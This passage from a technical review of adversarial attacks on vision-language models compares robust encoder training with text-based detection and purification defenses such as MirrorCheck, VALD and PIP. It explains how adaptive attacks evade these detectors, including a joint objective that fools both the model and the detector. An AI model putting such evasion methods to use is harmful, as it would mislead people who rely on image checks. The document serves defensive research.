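| Training | Clean images | Attacked images, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE plus class labels | 49.7% | 23.3% |
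| QT-AFT, full captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| QT-AFT, nouns only | 51.1% | 25.6% |
| QT-AFT, no adjectives or adverbs | 51.1% | 24.3% |
| QT-AFT, no nouns | 49.9% | 23.2% |
| QT-AFT, words in random order | 49.9% | 24.0% |

The most useful comparison is between labels and captions, since the encoder, images and perturbation budget stay the same. Captions added 2.5 points under attack. But on ImageNet itself, where the class names match the test exactly, TeCoA still scored much higher, at 32.8% against 19.6%.

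Removing adjectives and adverbs from captions lowered robustness by 1.5 points, so Waseda and colleagues conclude that describing objects' properties, such as color and shape, improves it. But reducing captions to nouns removes those words too, and that lowered robustness by only 0.2 points. Repeated training runs would show whether differences this small are real. The effect of wording does seem to depend on the task. On a test of textures, whose class names are adjectives, removing nouns from the captions raised accuracy under attack from 14.6% to 20.8%.

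The benefit was less clear with ViT-L/14, the larger encoder that LLaVA uses. QT-AFT averaged 24.7% under attack on 12 datasets, slightly below FARE's 25.5%, although its clean accuracy was higher (57.2% against 54.5%). The deficit comes from one medical dataset with two possible answers. FARE scored 48.0% on it with and without the attack, which would happen if it gave every image the same answer. Without that dataset, QT-AFT's average under attack is about 0.8 points higher than FARE's.

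In these tests, the captions helped only by shaping the encoder during training. The text at test time was a list of class names, which gave no evidence about which class was correct. Training on better text is therefore a different kind of protection than putting clean text in the prompt.

Newer methods still use language in training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also uses enriched descriptions to create the training attacks and reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder to limit how far the visual features drift during training.

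### Training on attacked text as well

TeCoA, FARE and QT-AFT attack only the image during training. Zhou and colleagues' method, MMCoA, also attacks the text, replacing one word, usually the class name. Its loss has two equally weighted parts:

L = 0.5 · L(attacked image, clean text) + 0.5 · L(clean image, attacked text)

Each part rewards the correct pairing, so every attacked input has a clean partner to guide it. The team decided against pairing attacked images with attacked texts because neither would usefully guide the other.

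The table shows accuracy after training and testing on ImageNet, with an image budget of 1/255.

| Training | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.9% | 17.6% | 3.5% | 64.6% |
| TeCoA | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% | 63.3% |
| MMCoA | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 67.8% |

MMCoA's largest gains are against attacks that change the text, which an image-only attacker cannot do. Against the image attack, it beat TeCoA by about 5 points on ImageNet and on a smaller version of it, but did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Zhou and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet and tested on other datasets, TeCoA was again slightly better against image attacks. They also tested MMCoA on retrieval, using Co-Attack.

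The team's ablation seems to show a much larger benefit, but much of it could come from the training settings. Training with only the first part of the loss gave 32.6% accuracy against image attacks on ImageNet, and adding the second part raised this by 14 points to 46.6%. The first part is essentially TeCoA's objective, yet TeCoA reached 41.5% in the main comparison, after the team had tuned TeCoA's learning rate and training time.

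Training on attacked text is a sensible precaution when an attacker can write the text, but there is little evidence that it helps when the text is clean.

### Robust-LLaVA and Double Visual Defense

TeCoA and FARE briefly fine-tune an existing encoder trained on ordinary images. Two later projects used adversarial training on a much larger scale and tested the result in complete VLMs.

Robust-LLaVA starts with encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially, first on captioned web images and then on ImageNet. The larger one, ViT-G, has about 1 billion parameters, compared with 304 million for LLaVA's usual encoder. Malik and colleagues then used ordinary images to train LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with the encoders' features.

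Double Visual Defense has two stages. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained an encoder called ΔCLIP from scratch on about a billion web images. During training, they altered the images to make them match the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match them to the right ones. They then used this encoder in ordinary LLaVA training to produce a VLM called ΔLLaVA.

The second stage, adversarial instruction tuning, attacks the whole VLM while it learns to answer questions. Each attack tries to make the model predict the wrong next word:

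minimize over weights, maximize over δ: −Σ_t log P( y_t | x + δ, y_{<t} )

Here y_t is the correct word at position t, and y_{<t} is the instruction and the correct words before it. The attacker changes only the image, so the model trains directly on combining clean text with an attacked image, which doesn't happen in any of the encoder-only methods. The team called the result Δ²LLaVA and trained one version at 4/255 and another at 8/255.

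The next table compares the two projects. Each study also tested LLaVA with FARE, which provides a common reference.

| Model | Captions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | VQA v2: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, Robust-LLaVA study | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 66.6% | 28.9% | 22.0% |
| Robust-LLaVA, ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 68.0% | 49.3% | 34.5% |
| FARE, Double Visual Defense study | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
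| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

ΔLLaVA scored much higher than Robust-LLaVA, but FARE's caption score under attack was also higher in the ΔLLaVA study, so the tests were not equally hard. Each model's caption score at 4/255 was roughly double FARE's in the same study. ΔLLaVA's advantage is clearer on unattacked images, where it scored close to ordinary LLaVA.

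Comparing ΔLLaVA with Δ²LLaVA comes closest to testing multimodal training directly, because both start with the same robust encoder. At 4/255, adversarial instruction tuning raised VQA accuracy by up to 5.3 points. At 8/255, it added 11.3 points, but only in the version trained at that budget, which also lost 5.3 points on clean images. Caption scores rose by at most about 5 points at either budget. Moving from FARE to ΔLLaVA added 29 points on VQA v2 at 4/255, so changing the encoder and retraining with it mattered far more.

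Even these smaller gains don't all come from the language model. During adversarial tuning, Wang and colleagues also updated the vision encoder, at one twentieth of the main learning rate, whereas ordinary LLaVA training leaves it frozen. They also updated the weights with a method that takes less computation. Repeating the experiment with a frozen encoder would show how much the language model learned about using clean text.

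The team also tried adversarial instruction tuning with the original CLIP encoder, and training failed completely. Other settings might have worked, but the failure fits the idea that a language model needs reasonably stable image features before it can learn to handle the remaining errors.

### Size, data and retraining

Both projects use a larger encoder than FARE, adversarially trained on far more data, and let the language model adapt to its features. Some of Malik and colleagues' other tests help separate the effects of these changes.

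**Size** has the smallest effect of the three in the available comparisons. With the same LLaVA training, moving from ViT-H (632 million parameters) to ViT-G (about 1 billion), an encoder from the same family, raised the caption score at 4/255 only from 73.6 to 76.6 and VQA accuracy from 48.8% to 49.3%. ΔCLIP is also a ViT-H, so its good results don't depend on an exceptionally large encoder. The step from LLaVA's usual encoder to ViT-H could still matter more, but no experiment isolates it.

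Retraining the language model on ordinary images provides no robustness by itself. When Malik and colleagues built a LLaVA with an ordinary ImageNet encoder, its caption score fell from 106.5 to 6.7 under a single APGD attack at 4/255. Retraining may still help a language model use robust features better. Testing this would require retraining LLaVA on FARE's features and comparing it with an unchanged LLaVA that uses FARE.

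Training the encoder on more data probably matters a great deal, but the evidence is indirect. A LLaVA built around a small robust encoder trained only on ImageNet scored 77.3 on clean photographs and 53.5 under the same attack. With ViT-G, the scores were 110.4 and 93.2. ViT-G was trained on much more varied images, but it was also several times as large. A fair test would compare encoders of the same size trained on different amounts of data.

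Attacks transferred well only between models with similar encoders, which suggests that most of the damage is specific to the encoder. Images optimized against LLaVA with FARE at 4/255 reduced that model's caption score to 35.4, but the ViT-G version, which uses the same type of language model, still scored 108.2 on them, nearly its score on clean images.

### Prompts and mixed encoders

Changing the prompt can still help once the encoder is robust. Malik and colleagues put a random sentence before the request for a caption. At 4/255, this raised the ViT-G model's score from 76.8 to 87.7, while LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder improved only from 3.0 to 5.3. The robust encoder had preserved more image information for the model to use. But the added sentence said nothing about the picture, so the gain may have come from disrupting an attack fitted to the usual prompt, as in Bhagwatkar and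 colleagues' experiments. None of these studies uses a true description of the picture, which would be a better test.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an attacked encoder can override a clean one. Malik and colleagues found a similar weakness in a LLaVA trained with both ViT-G and the original CLIP encoder. On clean photographs, its caption score was 125.9, almost the same as with CLIP alone. Under a single APGD attack at 4/255, its score fell to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for ViT-G alone. ViT-G still supplied largely undamaged features, but the language model relied on CLIP's corrupted ones. Combining ViT-G with FARE gave 64.8, close to the 61.1 for FARE alone.

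This model, too, had learned only from ordinary images, on which both encoders were reliable. Adversarial instruction tuning is meant to correct this kind of gap in training, but researchers have tested it mainly with questions and caption requests, which contain little evidence that the model could use in place of the image.

### What robust encoders cost

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On 13 datasets that the encoders had not trained on, Schlarmann and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 73.1% for the original CLIP, 67.0% for FARE and 60.0% for TeCoA, with both FARE and TeCoA trained at 2/255. At 4/255, FARE fell to 61.1% and TeCoA to 54.2%. LLaVA also hallucinated objects more often with the robust encoders. Its POPE score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

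Large-scale training reduces these losses in performance but requires much more computation. ΔLLaVA scored 84.8 on POPE and 45.1% on TextVQA, compared with 85.9 and 46.1% for ordinary LLaVA. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Robust-LLaVA avoided most of that computation by using existing encoders, but it scored only 24.3% on TextVQA, compared with 44.1% for ordinary LLaVA.

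Resistance to pixel attacks doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable on degraded images. When Malik and colleagues increased the fog in images from mild to severe, caption scores fell 14% with the original CLIP encoder, 84% with FARE and 57% with ViT-G. With JPEG compression, scores fell most with the original encoder, by 11%, compared with 8% for FARE and 2% for ViT-G. Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes, but fog changes the whole image.

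Robust encoders can also do worse on naturally difficult photographs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including six CLIP encoders trained with FARE or TeCoA. The six averaged 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers get them wrong, and 31.6% on real photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. Ordinary CLIP did better on both, although accuracy on standard ImageNet was comparable.

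Wang and colleagues' results show the same effect with the architecture held fixed. On ImageNet-A, the original ViT-L/14 scored 70.8%, while FARE scored 23.7% and TeCoA 19.8%, both trained at 4/255. The team suspects that brief training on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to that dataset. ΔCLIP scored 46.1%, almost the same as an ordinary CLIP-type model trained on public web data (46.5%), so ΔCLIP may score lower than the original CLIP because of its training data rather than adversarial training.

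The weakness to misleading labels is especially concerning because attackers may turn to written words when pixel noise stops working. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this. When they used a perturbation budget of 16/255 to make Δ²LLaVA output a chosen sentence, the optimized noise seemed to contain parts of that sentence as visible text. They suggest adding typographic attacks to the training.

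## Defense tests: using clean text to detect or repair an attacked image

Defenses can also use text to flag suspicious images or to repair them before the model answers. The source of the text matters in both cases. An attacker can't influence a question that the operator wrote in advance, but if the model writes a caption for the suspect image, the attack affects that caption even when the user's prompt is clean.

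Like other defenses, these checks need testing against adaptive attacks, which can include the detector in their objective:

minimize over δ: L_attack(x + δ) + λ · L_detector(x + δ)

The first term is low when the model gives the wrong answer, the second is low when the detector finds nothing suspicious, and λ sets the balance between them.

### Drawing what the model describes

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, test a caption by turning it back into a picture:

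1. The model under attack describes the suspect image.
2. A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new image from the description.
3. One or more image encoders compute feature vectors for both images. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, MirrorCheck flags the suspect image.

If a model captions an attacked photograph of sheep as "a dog on a sofa", the generator draws a dog on a sofa. The method can detect the attack because the false caption leads to an image that doesn't match the photograph.

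With BLIP-2 and one of the CLIP encoders, the average similarity was 0.71 for clean images and 0.44 for attacked ones. MirrorCheck caught 88% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean images. When it averaged the similarity over five encoders, it caught 78% to 91% of the attacks on four captioning models and wrongly flagged about 9% to 22% of the clean images.

The check can fail if the attack also fools the encoder that compares the images. With one encoder, attacked images were more similar to their redrawn versions than clean images were to theirs (0.81 against 0.75). MirrorCheck caught only 37% of the attacks with that encoder and wrongly flagged 64% of the clean images. The attacker had probably used the same encoder to compute the attack.

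A second version therefore picks the generator and encoders at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. Fares and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew all the available models. Gradients cannot pass through the caption's words, so the attacker trained a small network to connect the captioner's internal features directly to the generator. At 8/255, detection accuracy stayed above 98% when the defender used at least seven encoders, but the test included only ten image-target pairs.

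A second adaptive attack, with a different objective, was much better at evading the detector. When the attacker knew every encoder, detection accuracy was 55% to 75% without the added noise and 50% to 85% with it. Guessing would score 50% on a balanced test. Evading the detector weakened the attack, lowering the similarity between the model's captions and the attacker's target from 0.73 to between 0.60 and 0.67.

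### Captioning altered copies

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) compares the suspect image with ten copies of itself, slightly altered by cropping, blurring, compressing or hiding some of the pixels. These changes often weaken an attack fitted to exact pixel values, while the real content survives.

If the vision encoder's features for the copies stay close to those for the original, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, it captions the original and all ten copies, and VALD measures how much the captions disagree. If they disagree enough, a separate language model merges them into one caption that keeps the details most of them share. This resembles PDA's voting over questions, except that VALD varies the image instead of the wording.

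VALD detected at least 91% of the attacked images in every test and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. It also repaired most of the damage. One attack lowered LLaVA's caption score, which measures how well its captions match human-written ones, from 0.72 to 0.27, and VALD raised it back to 0.72. With the robust encoder FARE, the score was 0.57.

These attacks were not optimized against VALD, and one result suggests that an attacker who optimized over all four kinds of alteration might remove much of its benefit. M-Attack optimizes its noise over random crops. When Kadvil and colleagues used cropping as the only alteration, LLaVA's score under M-Attack was 0.359, the same as with no defense. Blurring alone raised it to 0.707.

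### Objects that do not belong together

Another kind of check uses knowledge of which objects normally occur together. Li, Zhu and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2020) applied this to object detectors, which locate and label everything in a scene. For each class of object, they trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each autoencoder learned how its class normally relates to the rest of a scene, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the label doesn't fit.

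On two standard sets of photographs, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.95 in most cases. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) checks an image for attacks by writing the detected objects as a sentence and using a language model to score how well each object fits with the others. The lowest score becomes the score for the whole image. In a scene with a keyboard, a monitor and a sheep, the sheep would probably cause the image to be flagged as attacked.

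The attacker can influence the list of objects because the attacked detector produces it. The attacker can't change what the language model has learned about normal scenes, but can choose a false label that fits them. For example, relabeling a sheep as a cow is much less suspicious than relabeling it as a microwave. *ADC* (2021) presents an attack designed to evade context checks. Unaltered photographs of unusual scenes could also cause false alarms.

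### Questions and prompts written in advance

*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) detects attacked images using text that the attacker can't influence. It gives the model an irrelevant yes/no question, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignores the answer. It records the model's attention to each of the 32 image vectors from the Q-Former as the model generates the first word. For InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B, PIP keeps the highest attention value for each vector in each of the language model's 32 layers. A simple classifier then uses the resulting 1,024 numbers per image to separate clean from attacked images.

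The team trained the classifier on 5,000 COCO photographs and versions of them attacked with end-to-end PGD at 8/255. On other COCO photographs, it caught 96.5% of these attacks and flagged about 1% of the clean images. On ImageNet photographs, it caught 93.8% but flagged 10% of the clean images. Flagging an image only when the classifier raised an alarm on three different questions lowered the ImageNet rates to 90.3% and about 6%.

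The team did not test an attack designed to evade PIP, but using a smaller perturbation may be enough. PIP caught only 38% of the attacks at 2/255, and even 1/255 ruined OpenFlamingo's captions in Schlarmann and Hein's tests. An attacker could also try to make the attention pattern look normal, and QAVA's success with random questions suggests that keeping PIP's question secret might not prevent this.

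*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measures how well its detector works against an attacker who takes the detector into account. The detector uses a CLIP-type model to compare an image with a fixed set of general prompts in seven categories. It summarizes the match scores in 43 numbers, which describe, for example, whether related prompts get similar scores and how much the scores change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small neural network then classifies the image.

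When the detector had trained on the same kind of attack, its AUC was mostly above 95%. Against attacks optimized to evade the detector, its average AUC fell to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of small photographs. Four detectors based on image features alone did worse, averaging 65% to 75%. The general prompts seem to provide a useful signal even against an informed attacker, though a much weaker one than the standard tests suggest.

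### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with good accuracy can still be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 images a day, 100 of them attacked, and uses a similarity check like MirrorCheck. Suppose also that similarity averages 0.72 for clean images and 0.47 for attacked ones, and is normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 0.10.

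| Flag images below | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90 of 100 | about 11,500 | 0.8% |
| 0.50 | 62 of 100 | about 1,400 | 4% |
| 0.40 | 24 of 100 | about 70 | 26% |

At a threshold of 0.60, the detection and false-alarm rates are close to MirrorCheck's results for BLIP-2, but more than 99% of the alarms are false. At 0.40, about one in four alarms is correct, but the detector misses 76 of the 100 attacks.

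MirrorCheck chooses the threshold that maximizes the difference between the share of attacked images caught and the share of clean images flagged. This works well when a test contains equal numbers of both, but causes far too many false alarms when nearly all images are clean. Real scores also don't follow a normal distribution exactly. One clean image in the BLIP-2 test had a similarity of only 0.15, far below the average for attacked images, so a low threshold would probably cause more false alarms than the table's figures indicate.

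PIP has the same problem. With ten clean images for every attacked one, its 10% false-alarm rate made half of its alarms false. At the same rate, with 999 clean images for every attacked one, only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does after one. Rejecting 11,500 legitimate images a day would be unacceptable for most platforms. In VALD, a false alarm only delays the answer, which takes up to about 23 seconds instead of 2, and the captions of clean images were as good as before.

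### Using a caption to clean the pixels

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before a model uses the image. A common method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The defender adds random noise to obscure the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model then restores a clean-looking image.

*Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (Singh and Subramanyam, 2023) uses a caption to guide image restoration. BLIP captions the suspect image, a diffusion model restores the image using the caption, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. In one example, an attack made the classifier mistake a truck for a ship, but BLIP's caption still mentioned a truck.

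On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 90% without an attack and 71.7% under an 8/255 attack in which the attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier. Accuracy fell to 62.6% under BPDA, a method for attacking defenses whose gradients are hard to compute. In BPDA, the attacker runs the real purifier but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. Averaging the gradient over several runs, to account for the purifier's randomness, reduced accuracy further to 45.0%.

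Even these adaptive attacks did not target BLIP. The caption stayed correct in the truck example because the attacker had optimized the image against a different model. An attacker who fooled both models could make BLIP caption the truck as a ship, which would guide the restoration toward a ship. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) avoids text guidance because attacks can corrupt captions, and uses the outlines in the image instead.

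It's also unclear how much the caption helped, because Singh and Subramanyam did not report results for the same purifier without it. An earlier purifier that used no text kept 70.0% accuracy under a similar adaptive attack, although its developers trained it on CIFAR-10 itself.

### CLIPure and its correction

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, leave the pixels alone and try to clean CLIP's feature vector. Their text is a fixed phrase with no class name, "a photo of a." One version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the image's vector z toward the phrase's vector t in ten steps:

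z ← z + η · ∇ cos(z, t)

Clean images should match this phrase better than attacked ones, so a closer match suggests a cleaner vector. The other version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model to estimate how plausible the vector is, given the same phrase.

CLIPure-Cos initially scored 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The team later found that a setting in their code had stopped the gradient from passing through the purification steps, so the attacks had not been properly adaptive.

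The test was repeated with Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores, not its gradients. CLIPure-Cos had 3.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and averaged 3.6% over 13 datasets, the same average as CLIP with no defense. CLIPure-Diff averaged about 60% against Square Attack, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

The correction also explains why CLIPure-Cos had seemed harmless to clean images. Its steps were so large that the vector swung back and forth, and after ten steps it pointed in almost the same direction as at the start. CLIPure-Cos therefore left both the clean features and the attacker's changes largely intact.

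### Adjusting the prompt for each image

Other methods adjust CLIP's text prompt for each image. *R-TPT* (2025) describes the basic procedure, called test-time prompt tuning. The system makes many altered copies of the image and keeps those for which CLIP's prediction has low entropy, meaning CLIP is confident. It then uses these copies to adjust the prompt's word vectors and classifies the image with the new prompt.

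An attack can make CLIP confident in a wrong answer, so selecting confident copies is risky. Suppose the image shows a sheep. One copy gives "dog" a probability of 97% and "sheep" 3%, while another, in which cropping has weakened the attack, gives "sheep" 60% and "dog" 40%. The first copy has the lower entropy (0.13 versus 0.67), so the procedure would select it even though its answer is wrong.

Newer methods try to correct for this. *R-TPT* combines the copies according to how reliable they seem, and *SS-TPT* (2026) uses estimates of their quality both to tune the prompt and to classify the image. *TAPT* (2024) also adjusts the prompts to bring the copies' features closer to statistics collected in advance from ImageNet.

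*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports that CLIP ViT-B/16 reached 45.7% accuracy on attacked images with its method, averaged over ImageNet and eight fine-grained datasets. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.0%. The method starts with a clean text prompt and adjusts it using the attacked image. Neither the original words nor the adjustment adds outside evidence about the object, so the gain more likely comes from evidence that survives in the altered copies of the image.

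Such results are weak evidence of robustness to an informed attacker unless the attack was optimized through the copying and tuning steps. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) distinguishes the two cases for a related defense that changes only the image. The defender adds a second perturbation, δ*(x), that moves the image's features as far as possible from their current position. The main experiments assume that the attacker doesn't know about this defense. The paper also describes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker computes the loss on x + δ*(x) instead of x. CLIPure's correction shows that results can depend heavily on doing this step correctly.

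### What a trusted caption would add

None of these methods checks the image against a specific caption from a source that the attacker can't influence. Such a caption should be a stronger check than a generic prompt, because it contains evidence about what the image ought to show.

Suppose a photograph of sheep has a similarity of 0.20 with "a photo of a" and 0.32 with "two sheep in a field". An attack that makes the features resemble those of a dog might lower the second score to 0.18 but leave the first at 0.20, since "a photo of a" fits dogs just as well. Defenders can therefore use the specific caption to detect changed content, but the generic phrase only to detect features that look unnatural.

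The caption also has to come from outside the attacked model. Fares and colleagues used CLIP to compare images directly with the attacked models' own captions, and detection accuracy was only 51% to 62%. Many of these attacks had moved the image's features toward the false caption, so the two would match. An attacker can't change a trusted caption, so to avoid detection they would have to keep the image close to "two sheep in a field" while making the model answer "dog".

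An attacker might be able to mislead the VLM while passing a CLIP-based check. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, one attack did the reverse, fooling CLIP's matching but leaving LLaVA able to name most of the objects. A fair test would therefore give the attacker access to the caption and the checking model.

Trusted captions are also rare because they require an independent record, such as a shop's product data or a news agency's archive. The descriptions that Cui and colleagues added to their prompts require such a record too.

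The check is most useful when the caption and the question concern different things. A shop may know that a returned product is a red kettle and ask a VLM whether the customer's photograph shows a damaged handle. If the photograph does not match "a red kettle", the shop has reason to distrust the answer. But if an attack changes only how the handle looks to the model, the photograph could still pass the check.
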